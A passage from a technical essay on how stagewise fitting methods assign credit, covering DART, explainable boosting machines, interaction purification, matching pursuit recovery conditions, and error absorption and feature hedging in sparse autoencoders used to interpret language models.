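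The rescaling prevents double counting. If the one dropped tree contributed 10 on some example, the new tree will learn to contribute roughly 10 too, and halving both keeps their total at about 10. Dropping no trees gives ordinary boosting, while dropping all of them every time gives something like a random forest, in which each tree fits the full target independently.

DART beat ordinary boosting at every ensemble size on the CT task, with a squared error of 27.98 against 29.28 at 1,000 trees. On a web-search ranking task, it raised the score from 46.31 to 46.70. On face detection, ordinary boosting was more accurate at three of five ensemble sizes, but the best model overall used DART, with 97.14 percent accuracy against 97.07 for the best ordinary model. DART's trees also contributed far more evenly than those of ordinary boosting. This is weak evidence that the trees learned distinct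 structure, because DART evens out contributions by making new trees duplicate part of what the dropped trees did.

### Explainable boosting machines

Most users of boosting never look at single trees. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an exception of a kind, because its purpose is to show how much each input variable contributes. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced its first implementation in Microsoft's open-source package of that name. An EBM predicts

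$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j),$$

where $g$ adapts the sum to the type of outcome (for a plain numerical outcome it does nothing). Every tree sees only one variable. After training, the software adds up all the trees for a variable into a single curve $f_j$, which the user can plot. No tree needs a meaning of its own, but the curves do.

*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the training procedure. The algorithm fits a shallow tree on the first variable and multiplies it by a low learning rate. It then fits a tree on the second variable to the residual, continues through the remaining variables, and repeats the cycle. Nori and colleagues state that the learning rate is very low "so that feature order does not matter", and that cycling reduces the effects of correlated variables. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*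 page repeats both claims.

We can test these claims on the example of $y = x_1$, with an irrelevant $x_2$ correlated with $x_1$ at 0.8. To keep the algebra short, we give each variable a slope instead of a curve. With full-size steps, the result depends heavily on order. Fitting $x_1$ first gives the correct slopes of 1 and 0, while fitting $x_2$ first gives $x_2$ a slope of 0.8 and $x_1$ only 0.36. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first cycle gives $x_1$ about 0.010 and $x_2$ about 0.008 in either order, so the claim about order is right.

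The credit is still wrong, because both orders now make the same mistake. As the steps become infinitely small, the slopes follow a smooth path for which Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the general formula. Here it becomes

$$\beta_1(t) = 1 - \tfrac12\big(e^{-0.2t} + e^{-1.8t}\big), \qquad \beta_2(t) = \tfrac12\big(e^{-0.2t} - e^{-1.8t}\big),$$

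where $t$ is the number of cycles times the learning rate.

| Cycles at learning rate 0.01 | Slope of $x_1$ | Slope of $x_2$ | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 76.9% |
| 137 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 93.6% |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 99.8% |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The two exponents explain the false credit. The shared part of $x_1$ and $x_2$ varies a lot, so training fits their sum quickly, at rate 1.8. Separating their effects depends on their difference, which training fits nine times more slowly. Early on, the model mainly captures the outcome's rise when both variables rise, so it divides the credit almost equally between them. The slope of $x_2$ peaks at 0.34 and reaches zero only at convergence.

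Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 cycles at a learning rate of 0.01 for the best results. That would be more than enough here, but at a correlation of 0.99 the irrelevant variable would still have a slope of 0.30 after 5,000 cycles, even though the model would explain 99.8 percent of the variance.

In practice, training rarely runs to convergence, because the later rounds fit noise. InterpretML's tuning guide lists a billion rounds as the ideal maximum, with early stopping expected to end training long before then. By default, the software stops after 100 rounds without sufficient improvement on a held-out sample. Stopping early is usually sensible for prediction. Ali and colleagues prove that at every point on the path, the expected error of the slopes is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large squared slopes. Ridge regression gives false credit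 for the same reason. With a penalty of 0.2, which corresponds to stopping at 500 cycles, it gives $x_1$ a slope of 0.70 and $x_2$ a slope of 0.20.

Correlated variables can also cause problems when analysts require a curve never to fall, for example so that higher debt never lowers predicted risk. The documentation of InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* advises against imposing this constraint during training, because boosting may compensate through a correlated variable and so hide the violation. It suggests adjusting the curve after training instead.

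Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, modify the boosting algorithm to average the trees instead of summing them, and prove that each centered curve then converges to the solution of a form of ridge regression. This yields a confidence interval for every curve, which ordinary EBMs can only approximate by retraining on many resampled datasets. The proofs assume that the true outcome is a sum of one-variable curves plus noise.

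### Greedy and cyclic training

Forward stagewise regression, which always updates the best predictor, gives $x_2$ no credit when $y = x_1$. However, this greedy selection can make the opposite error to cycling and miss a weak effect that is real. If $y = x_1 + 0.1x_2$, greedy training leaves $x_2$ at zero until the slope of $x_1$ reaches 0.9. By then the model explains 96.9 percent of the variance, and anyone who stopped there would conclude that $x_2$ had no effect.

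In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of training on records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, predicting who would reoffend. The cyclic EBM showed clear effects of race and gender. A greedy version, with almost the same cross-entropy (0.589 against 0.586), showed little or none. They concede that there is no easy way to judge which is closer to the causal truth, but they prefer the cyclic model for audits because it makes a possible bias visible to the user, whereas in the greedy model the bias can stay hidden in correlated variables.

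They also ran a test in which the true model was known, keeping the inputs of six real datasets and generating new outcomes from additive models of five types. On a scale where the worst algorithm for a dataset scores 0 and the best 100, the cyclic EBM averaged 38 in its least favorable cases and the greedy version 23. Algorithms tended to do best on outcomes generated by a model of their own type, so even this ranking depends on which type of model one expects to fit the true relationship.

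Since February 2024, InterpretML has mixed cyclic and greedy steps by default, and it now takes ten greedy steps for each cyclic one. A developer explains in the GitHub thread *Some hyperparameter questions* that pure cycling tended to overfit some variables and underfit others. According to the documentation, the change may alter the learned curves, so two versions of the package can credit variables differently on the same data.

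### Main effects and interactions

An EBM can also include terms for pairs of variables, $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$, to represent interactions. This creates a new ambiguity, which remains even after perfect training. Suppose a safe opens only if two people both turn their keys, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for a turned key and 0 otherwise. The outcome is

$$x_1 x_2 = x_1 + x_2 - \text{OR}(x_1, x_2),$$

where OR equals 1 if at least one key is turned. On the left, neither key has an effect of its own (a main effect) and the interaction is positive. On the right, each key has a main effect of 1 and the interaction is negative. The predictions are identical, so no amount of data can favor one description over the other.

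Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, resolve the ambiguity with a convention from the analysis of variance. An interaction may contain only what main effects cannot express. For a pair of variables this means

$$\sum_{x_i} w(x_i, x_j)\, f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x_j,$$

and the same with $i$ and $j$ exchanged, where $w$ is the share of the data at each combination of values. Their algorithm reaches this form by moving averages out of the interaction table. It subtracts each row's average and adds it to the main effect of that row's variable, then does the same for the columns, and repeats until every average is zero. Finally it moves the average of each main effect into the constant. Every subtraction has a matching addition, so the predictions never change.

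For the safe, with all four combinations equally common, both descriptions end up as

$$0.25 + 0.5(x_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(x_2 - 0.5) + (x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5).$$

Purification can have a large effect on real models. In a boosted model of California house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this. Lengerich and colleagues also examined a forerunner of the EBM that fits interactions only to the residual of the main effects, to keep the two apart. On intensive-care records, purification still considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Fitting the main effects first had not kept them out of the interactions, because any part of a main effect that the first stage misses stays in the residual, where a pair term can absorb it.

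The convention determines the terms for a given function and data distribution, so two analysts with equivalent models will report the same effects, provided that no variable is an exact function of the others. Main effects receive the shared credit by stipulation, not because they have been shown to deserve it. Each key therefore gets a main effect of 0.5, although turning one key alone never opens the safe.

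The answer can also depend heavily on the choice of distribution. If each person independently turns the key 90 percent of the time, the interaction accounts for 5 percent of the variance in whether the safe opens. If each does so 10 percent of the time, it accounts for 82 percent, even though the lock is the same. Lengerich and colleagues likewise found that the strength of main effects in a model of recidivism scores varied with the distribution they chose.

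Purification also cannot correct false credit assigned during training, because it preserves the model's function. If training stops at $0.58x_1 + 0.34x_2$, the EBM has no interaction to purify, and $x_2$ keeps its slope of 0.34.

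## Matching pursuit: when greedy selection finds the right atoms

Matching pursuit picks its components from an existing dictionary, whereas boosting builds each new component during training. This makes the question of credit more precise, because if a signal is a sum of a few atoms in the dictionary, the procedure either finds those atoms or picks others and then has to correct for them.

When a dictionary has more atoms than the signal has dimensions, the signal has infinitely many exact representations, and the usual aim is to find one that uses few atoms. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, note that finding the optimal representation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

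### The two algorithms

*Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced a greedy shortcut. Every atom has length 1, and the residual starts as the whole signal, $r = x$. The method then repeats three steps.

1. Compute the inner product $\langle r, d_j\rangle$ of the residual with every atom.
2. Pick the atom $d$ whose inner product $c$ is largest in absolute value.
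3. Add $c\,d$ to the approximation and subtract it from the residual.

Matching pursuit is the regression procedure that Freund and colleagues analyzed, but with a single signal instead of a dataset and inner products instead of correlations. If two atoms have an inner product of 0.8 and $x = d_1 + d_2$, their coefficients exactly match those in the earlier table of refitting cycles and never quite reach 1.

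Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, objected that matching pursuit's approximation after any finite number of steps is generally not the best that the chosen atoms allow. Their version picks atoms by the same rule but refits all the coefficients jointly after each pick. It fits the residual with the part of the new atom that the earlier ones cannot reproduce (the residualized predictor of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem), then adjusts the earlier coefficients for the overlap. The new residual is orthogonal to every atom chosen so far, so the algorithm never picks the same atom twice.

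Pati and colleagues compared plain and orthogonal matching pursuit on a dictionary of 351 wavelets. When the signal was an exact sum of three of them, the orthogonal version finished in three steps, and plain matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation. On a more complex signal, the orthogonal version still took fewer steps but needed three to eight times as much computation as the plain version to reach a given error.

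### A wrong first pick

Refitting changes the coefficients after a pick, but both algorithms can pick the wrong atom to begin with. Take three atoms in three dimensions,

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1, 0), \qquad d_3 = (0.6,\ 0.6,\ 0.529),$$

and the signal $x = d_1 + d_2 = (1, 1, 0)$. Its inner product with each true atom is 1, but with $d_3$ it is 1.2, because $d_3$ overlaps with both. Both algorithms therefore start with $d_3$. (At the second step $d_1$ and $d_2$ tie, and the table takes $d_1$ first.)

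| Step | Atom picked | Matching pursuit: coefficients of $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | Squared error | Orthogonal version: coefficients of $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d_3$ | 0, 0, 1.2 | 0.560 | 0, 0, 1.2 | 0.560 |
| 2 | $d_1$ | 0.28, 0, 1.2 | 0.482 | 0.44, 0, 0.94 | 0.438 |
| 3 | $d_2$ | 0.28, 0.28, 1.2 | 0.403 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

After three steps, plain matching pursuit has reproduced 80 percent of the signal's squared length. It gives $d_3$, which is not in the signal, more than four times the coefficient it gives either true atom. Any attribution of behavior to features would start from these coefficients. The residual, $(0, 0, -0.635)$, comes entirely from the third coordinate of $d_3$.

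Only a smaller coefficient on $d_3$ can remove this residual. If the algorithm may add negative amounts, it picks $d_3$ again, adds −0.336 to its coefficient, then returns to $d_1$ and $d_2$. Each round shrinks the false coefficient on $d_3$ by 28 percent, and the coefficient falls below 0.01 after 46 steps in total. If the algorithm may add only positive amounts, it stops with the residual at $(0, 0, -0.635)$, because no atom has a positive inner product with that residual. A joint fit with nonnegative coefficients would have found the exact answer.

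The orthogonal version gives $d_3$ a coefficient of zero once both true atoms are selected, but it takes three picks to represent a sum of two atoms. If it had stopped after two, as an SAE limited to two active features would, it would have returned coefficients of 0.94 on the false atom and 0.44 on one of the true atoms.

### The exact recovery condition

Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, worked out when this cannot happen. Let the signal be a sum of $k$ linearly independent true atoms. For any other atom $\psi$ in the dictionary, find the combination $c_1d_1 + \dots + c_kd_k$ of true atoms that comes closest to it. The exact recovery condition is that

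$$|c_1| + |c_2| + \dots + |c_k| < 1 \quad \text{for every such } \psi.$$

The proof is short. As long as the algorithm has picked only true atoms, the residual $r$ is itself a combination of true atoms. The part of $\psi$ that lies outside their span is orthogonal to $r$, so it adds nothing to the inner product:

$$|\langle r, \psi\rangle| = \Big|\sum_i c_i \langle r, d_i\rangle\Big| \le \Big(\sum_i |c_i|\Big)\max_i |\langle r, d_i\rangle| < \max_i |\langle r, d_i\rangle| .$$

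Some true atom therefore has a larger inner product with the residual than any false one, so the next pick is right. The argument applies to the first residual, which is the signal, and then to each later one. The orthogonal version never repeats an atom, so it finds all $k$ atoms and their exact coefficients in $k$ steps. Tropp credits Gribonval and Nielsen with observing that the proof also covers plain matching pursuit, which never picks a false atom under this condition but may need to revisit the true ones many times. The same condition guarantees that basis pursuit succeeds, a joint method that finds the exact representation with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

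In the three-atom example, the closest combination to $d_3$ is $0.6d_1 + 0.6d_2$. The coefficients sum to 1.2, so the condition fails.

The condition depends only on which atoms are present, not on the size of their coefficients. When it fails, matching pursuit will select a wrong atom for some signals made from those atoms, but may still succeed on others. For $x = d_1 + t\,d_2$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, the inner product with $d_3$ is $0.6(1+t)$, which exceeds the inner product with $d_1$, equal to 1, only when $t$ is above two-thirds. When $t$ is below two-thirds, matching pursuit picks $d_1$, then $d_2$, and recovers $x$ exactly after two steps. Greedy selection therefore works better when the true coefficients differ a lot in size.

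Tropp proves that the condition is close to the best possible. If every sum of $k$ atoms has a unique representation and the condition fails for some set, the orthogonal version will fail to recover some signal built from that set. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares*, prove that some dictionaries even contain sets of atoms that the orthogonal version never recovers.

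### Coherence

Checking the condition requires knowing the true atoms, which is usually what one wants to find out. Coherence gives a test that needs only the dictionary. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, written $\mu$. Greedy selection recovers every sum of $k$ atoms if

$$k < \frac12\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big).$$

To see why, let the residual be $a_1d_1 + \dots + a_kd_k$, with $a_1$ the largest coefficient in absolute value. The residual's inner product with $d_1$ is at least $|a_1|(1-(k-1)\mu)$ in absolute value, because each of the other $k-1$ atoms can cancel at most $\mu|a_1|$. A false atom's inner product with each of the $k$ true atoms is at most $\mu$ in absolute value, so its inner product with the residual is at most $k\mu|a_1|$. Matching pursuit therefore selects a true atom if $k\mu < 1-(k-1)\mu$, which rearranges to the bound $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$.

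In the three-atom example, $\mu$ is 0.6 and the bound is 1.33, so the guarantee covers only signals made of a single atom. The bound is also very restrictive for SAEs. Tropp cites a lower limit on the coherence of $N$ atoms in $n$ dimensions, $\mu \ge \sqrt{(N-n)/(n(N-1))}$. For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions this limit is 0.041, so even the best possible dictionary of this size is guaranteed to work for at most 12 active atoms. SAEs of this size often use several times as many.

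Coherence reflects only the most similar pair of atoms, so it can be far too pessimistic. Cumulative coherence, or the Babel function $\mu_1(k)$, is a finer measure. It is the largest total overlap between one atom and any $k$ others. Greedy selection succeeds for a sum of $k$ atoms whenever $\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1$. Tropp gives the example of a dictionary of fading pulses that start at different times, where neighbors have an inner product of 0.2. Coherence alone guarantees that greedy selection recovers sums of up to two pulses. But the overlaps shrink so fast with distance that their total stays below 0.5, so the Babel condition guarantees recovery for any finite number of pulses.

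Tropp has a weaker result for signals that, like activations, are not exact sums of a few atoms. If $\mu_1(k) \le 1/3$, the orthogonal version's error with $k$ atoms is at most $\sqrt{1+6k}$ times the smallest error that any $k$ atoms could achieve. Until the error falls to that level, every pick is guaranteed to belong to the best set. With $k = 10$, the guarantee no longer applies once the error is within about eight times the optimum. Early picks, made while the residual is large, are therefore better supported than late ones. Davis and colleagues reached a related conclusion for plain matching pursuit, which they describe as a chaotic map that drives residuals toward a kind of generic noise, defined relative to the dictionary.

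### An SAE with matching pursuit as its encoder

The usual SAE encoder computes every activation in one pass from the original input, so an atom that is absent from the input can activate if it resembles one that is present. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces this encoder with matching pursuit and calls the result an MP-SAE. The MP-SAE subtracts the constant $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input activation, runs pursuit steps on the remainder, and returns the coefficients as feature activations. It uses the same atoms for encoding and decoding, which roughly halves the number of parameters. Training runs all the steps and then adjusts the dictionary to reduce the final reconstruction error.

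After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen. If $r' = r - (d^\top r)\,d$ is the new residual, then

$$d^\top r' = d^\top r - (d^\top r)(d^\top d) = 0,$$

because $d^\top d = 1$. By Pythagoras, the squared error falls by exactly $(d^\top r)^2$, so more steps can never make the reconstruction worse.

The proof covers only the latest atom. In the three-atom example, the residual was orthogonal to $d_3$ after the first step but had an inner product of −0.336 with it after the third. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that trained MP-SAEs often have residuals nearly orthogonal to all the earlier atoms, but the algorithm does not guarantee this.

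*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a companion paper by Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), restates Mallat and Zhang's theorem that matching pursuit eventually reproduces everything in the span of the dictionary. The theorem assumes that atoms are selected by the absolute value of the inner product, but the paper's printed algorithm selects the largest signed inner product. The three-atom example is a counterexample under that rule. Its atoms span the whole space, yet after three steps the largest signed inner product is zero, and the encoder stays at $(0, 0, -0.635)$ however long it runs.

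### One dictionary reused, or a new one trained

An MP-SAE has one dictionary and fits residuals in stages as it computes the activations for each input. The same atom may come first on one input and tenth on another. Training updates all the atoms together, so it can correct an early atom instead of adjusting a late one to compensate. By contrast, in a series of SAEs such as that of Gadgil and colleagues, each new SAE learns its own dictionary from the residuals its predecessors left.

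Greedy selection from a fixed dictionary can assign credit wrongly by choosing the wrong atom or giving the right one the wrong coefficient, as it did with $d_1$ and $d_2$, but it does not alter the atoms. A dictionary trained on residuals can contain directions that exist only because of earlier errors, like the second stump's split in the boosting example. The recovery condition assumes that the right atoms are already in the dictionary, so it does not guarantee that a learned dictionary contains them.

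### The tree of 20 concepts

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested dictionary learning on artificial data with known directions. The data has 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, made up of 11 parents and nine children, with three of the parents having three children each. Every input contains one parent and at most one of its children, for an average of 1.36 active concepts. Parents are orthogonal to children, following evidence from Park and colleagues that language models tend to represent the levels of a hierarchy this way. The experimenters varied the overlap among parents and among children of the same parent.

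The MP-SAE was compared with a ReLU SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. With no overlap, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, with the parent's activation too low whenever a child was present. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but it gave siblings negative correlations that the true concepts did not have, and some of its runs failed altogether. The MP-SAE recovered all the directions and activations exactly, both with no overlap and at a correlation of 0.3.

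At 0.6 its recovery was partial. At 0.9 every method did badly. The MP-SAE kept the levels of the tree separate there but used only one child atom per parent.

On this tree, a false atom overlaps with at most one of the true atoms in an input, so the sum in the recovery condition equals the correlation between siblings and stays below 1. With the true dictionary, matching pursuit would therefore pick the right atoms even at a correlation of 0.9. The failures at high correlation come from learning the dictionary rather than from greedy selection.

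The success at low correlation is probably due in part to the lack of refitting. Without refitting, overlap between atoms that occur together leaves an error, so an MP-SAE can improve its fit by making those atoms orthogonal. This is the correct solution on this tree because the experimenters built it with orthogonal atoms. In *SynthSAEBench* the true directions overlapped, which may help explain why matching-pursuit SAEs recovered them poorly.

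### Results on images and text

On activations from four vision models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that the MP-SAE explained more variance than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active features. As measured by the Babel function, the MP-SAE's dictionary as a whole was more coherent than the other SAEs' dictionaries, but the atoms active on any one input were less coherent. The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories.

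Low overlap among active atoms is partly a product of the encoder. Once the encoder subtracts an atom, the residual has little left in that direction, so the encoder is unlikely to select a similar atom next. The result shows that the MP-SAE can keep near-duplicate atoms without using them together, but it is only weak evidence that the network's own concepts are orthogonal when they occur together.

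In practice too, the MP-SAE's error on one of the vision models kept falling as the number of steps grew, even past the number used in training. TopK SAEs often got worse beyond their training value of $k$, and ReLU SAEs leveled off. Steady improvement is useful when the number of features in an activation is unknown. However, the error in the three-atom example also fell at every step, from 2 to 0.56, 0.48 and 0.40, even though the wrong atom had the largest coefficient throughout. On the small language model, the variety of feature combinations rose with the number of active features and then fell, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* interprets as redundancy among the later picks.

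Costa and colleagues examined the order in which atoms were selected for MNIST handwritten digits, using 1,000 atoms and ten steps per image. Atoms with large coefficients tended to come first and looked like complete, idealized digits, while later atoms looked like pen strokes. They see this as a hint of hierarchy, from coarse structure to fine detail. However, the same order would also appear if the first atom were a poor match and the strokes corrected it. The reconstructions don't show whether a stroke picked at step five is a stroke in the image or an adjustment to the digit picked at step one.

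The experiment on models that embed images and captions in a shared space has a similar ambiguity. Standard SAEs mostly learned features that responded only to images or only to text, while many MP-SAE features responded to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that early steps remove what is specific to images or to text, leaving shared meaning in the residual. This is a hypothesis, and a feature's response to both kinds of input does not by itself show that it represents a shared meaning.

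The paper does not present the MP-SAE as a superior design. It says the method assumes an encoder can extract features one at a time, each orthogonal to the earlier ones, and may work poorly on flat, entangled or categorical structure. It also says greedy selection is not guaranteed to find the best overall solution and may be brittle under extreme noise.

### Better selection from trained dictionaries

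Researchers can also keep a trained SAE's dictionary and replace only its encoder. This tests how much of the SAE's error comes from choosing and weighting atoms badly. Such mistakes matter for credit assignment. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that wrong activations credit features incorrectly, however good the reconstruction is.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) ran orthogonal matching pursuit on frozen dictionaries. One ordinary SAE had 4,096 atoms and was trained on 512-dimensional activations from the small language model Pythia-70M. Matching pursuit cut its reconstruction error from 34.3 to 27.0 percent of the activation's length, with 64 active features in both cases. On expander SAEs, which save storage by restricting each atom to a few coordinates, the error fell by 15 to 25 percent.

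The gain came mostly from choosing different atoms. In one comparison, on expander SAEs with seven coordinates per atom, the trained encoder had a relative error of 0.570. Picking all 64 atoms at once and then refitting their coefficients reduced the error to 0.546. Picking them one at a time from successive residuals, with refitting, reduced it to 0.458. Two encoders that use the same dictionary can thus attribute the same activation to substantially different features.

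On larger models, Mendoza-Smith found that the new encoder raised loss recovered with the most restricted dictionaries from 82.8 to 90.1 percent on Qwen2.5-3B and from 60.8 to 72.6 percent on Llama-3.2-1B. It added less than one percentage point for ordinary SAEs with far smaller dictionaries but the same number of learned decoder values. But the pursuit ran 135 times slower than the trained encoder on the most restricted dictionary for Pythia-70M and about 11,000 times slower on the ordinary SAE, which limits it to offline analysis.

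None of this shows that the newly chosen atoms are the right ones, because the true activations are unknown. Mendoza-Smith proves recovery guarantees for expander dictionaries, but the trained dictionaries fell well short of the requirements at every setting. The ordinary SAE has 64 active features, also far more than the 12 that a coherence guarantee could cover with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions. These are worst-case conditions, so missing them does not prove that the selection is wrong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several sparse sets of activations can fit an input equally well even when the dictionary is fixed.

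Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, trained full SAEs with different encoders on activations from the vision model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, allowing 32 active features. One encoder, IHT, starts from a one-pass estimate and repeatedly adjusts all the feature activations together, keeping the 32 largest. Added loss is the rise in cross-entropy when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations.

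| Encoder | CLIP: explained variance | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: explained variance | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

On the language model, the encoders explain almost the same amount of variance, but matching pursuit degrades predictions less than half as much as TopK does. Vompa attributes this to a few very large activations in language models. Greedy subtraction can remove these before they distort the estimates of smaller ones, as in the three-atom example when $t$ was small. This explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is circular. The histogram that shows strongly decaying activations comes from the trained SAEs, and matching pursuit tends to produce such a decay itself, even when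 overlapping atoms contribute equally.

Recovering the right activations also depends on the dictionary. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) kept trained dictionaries fixed and recomputed the activations for each input with FISTA, an iterative method that fits them jointly under a sparsity penalty. FISTA recovered the true activations better than the trained encoders did, and the improvement was larger for dictionaries closer to the true one.

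## Absorbed error and distinct structure defined

A residual can be split into structure that the earlier components could not express and mistakes that they made. Let $\hat g$ be the sum of the earlier components as trained, and let $g^*$ be the sum they would produce in a joint fit that includes the new component. Then

$$r = x - \hat g = \underbrace{(x - g^*)}_{\text{missing structure}} + \underbrace{(g^* - \hat g)}_{\text{earlier error}} .$$

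A component represents distinct structure to the extent that it fits the first part and absorbs error to the extent that it fits the second.

In least-squares regression, the slope divides in the same way. When $y = x_1 + x_2$ and the correlation is 0.8, a joint fit gives the first component as $x_1$, but stage one gives $1.8x_1$. The residual is $x_2$ (missing structure) plus $-0.8x_1$ (earlier error). Regressing each part on $x_2$ gives slopes of 1 and −0.64, which sum to the fitted slope of 0.36, so the correction for the earlier error cancels most of the real effect of $x_2$.

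For a language model, nobody knows $g^*$, and several joint fits may be equally good. Three criteria can stand in for it.

1. **Refitting.** The component keeps its contribution when all the components train together against the full target.
2. **Recurrence.** A similar component appears when the order of fitting, the random seed or the size of the dictionary changes.
3. **Use.** The component matches something the network computes with, so changing it alters the network's behavior as its description predicts.

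Refitting follows most directly from the definition, but it fails if the refit has the same flaw as the original fit, as happened with the shrunken slope. Recurrence is easier to check, but a procedure can produce the same error repeatedly. People usually mean use when they call a feature a cause, and use is the hardest of the three to establish.

### The tilted dog atom

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on a finding by Park and colleagues about how language models represent specific concepts. The vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Two dimensions are enough to show how a correction can look like a concept. Suppose a plain dog is $(1,0)$, a labrador adds $(0,1)$ to give $(1,1)$, and a quarter of dogs are labradors.

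Suppose stage one has a single atom and no constant. The atom with the lowest squared error is the leading eigenvector of

$$E[xx^\top] = \tfrac34\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},$$

which is about $(0.957, 0.290)$. It points 17 degrees away from "dog", toward "labrador". The tilt reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.174.

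Every residual now lies along the perpendicular direction $(-0.290, 0.957)$, with coefficient −0.29 for plain dogs and +0.67 for labradors. SAE activations cannot be negative, so a second stage needs two atoms to fit both values: one along $(-0.290, 0.957)$ that fires on labradors, and one in the opposite direction that fires on plain dogs. Anyone labeling the plain-dog atom by the inputs that activate it would call it "dog but not labrador".

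That second atom only absorbs error. A joint fit can represent a plain dog exactly as $(1,0)$, so a plain dog's whole residual comes from the tilt. A labrador's residual is $(-0.193, 0.639)$, which is the missing $(0,1)$ plus an error of $(-0.193, -0.361)$. The labrador atom therefore combines something real with a correction.

The "dog but not labrador" atom appears only under some conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the best nonnegative dictionary for data along a single line when the sparsity penalty is weak. If more than half the data are at the minimum value, one atom is enough, because the constant can take that value. Otherwise the best dictionary has two opposite atoms. If every input were a dog, three-quarters of the residuals would equal −0.29, and the constant, rather than an atom, would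 absorb the error. In ordinary text, most inputs have nothing to do with dogs and their residual is zero, so the constant stays at zero and both atoms appear.

### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named the tilt in stage one *feature hedging*. When an SAE has too few atoms to give two correlated features one each, it mixes part of one feature into the atom for the other, because this lowers the squared error. Tilting the dog atom by a small angle $\theta$ raises its inner product with a labrador by about $\theta$ and lowers its inner product with a plain dog by only about $\theta^2/2$, so some tilt reduces the error however rare labradors are.

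Chanin and colleagues trained single-atom SAEs on artificial data in which a child feature accompanied its parent 20 percent of the time. The atom contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the 0.24 that the eigenvector calculation gives. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because a child that never occurs without its parent cannot make the atom fire more often. The penalty did help when the two features were correlated but the second could also occur alone. When the features tended to avoid each other, the atom contained a negative amount of the second.

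Hedging is a mistake in an early atom, and error absorption occurs when a later component compensates for that mistake because the early atom cannot change. If the early atom can change, it should lose the borrowed direction once a new atom represents it. To test this on language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 atoms to trained SAEs and continued training on 250 million tokens. As a control, they also continued training the original SAEs on the same tokens. They then measured how much further the old atoms had shifted along the new atoms' directions than along random directions.

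On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536 atoms, the largest size tested. In one example, a new atom responded to style sheets in web pages. The old atom that lost most of that direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to style sheets. In a series of SAEs trained on residuals, the old atoms are frozen, so this repair cannot happen.

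### Joint refitting and feature absorption

Two atoms are enough to represent every dog exactly, and more than one pair works. The table compares two such pairs with the stagewise result, averaging over dogs.

| Dictionary | Atoms | Squared error | Active atoms | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted atom | (0.957, 0.290) | 0.174 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Tilted atom and second stage | (0.957, 0.290), (−0.290, 0.957), (0.290, −0.957) | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
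| Parent and child | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Feature absorption | (1, 0), (0.707, 0.707) | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |

A refit that minimized only squared error would leave the stagewise dictionary unchanged, because its error is already zero. When the objective also includes sparsity, both two-atom dictionaries are better, and neither has an atom that points along $(0.290, -0.957)$.

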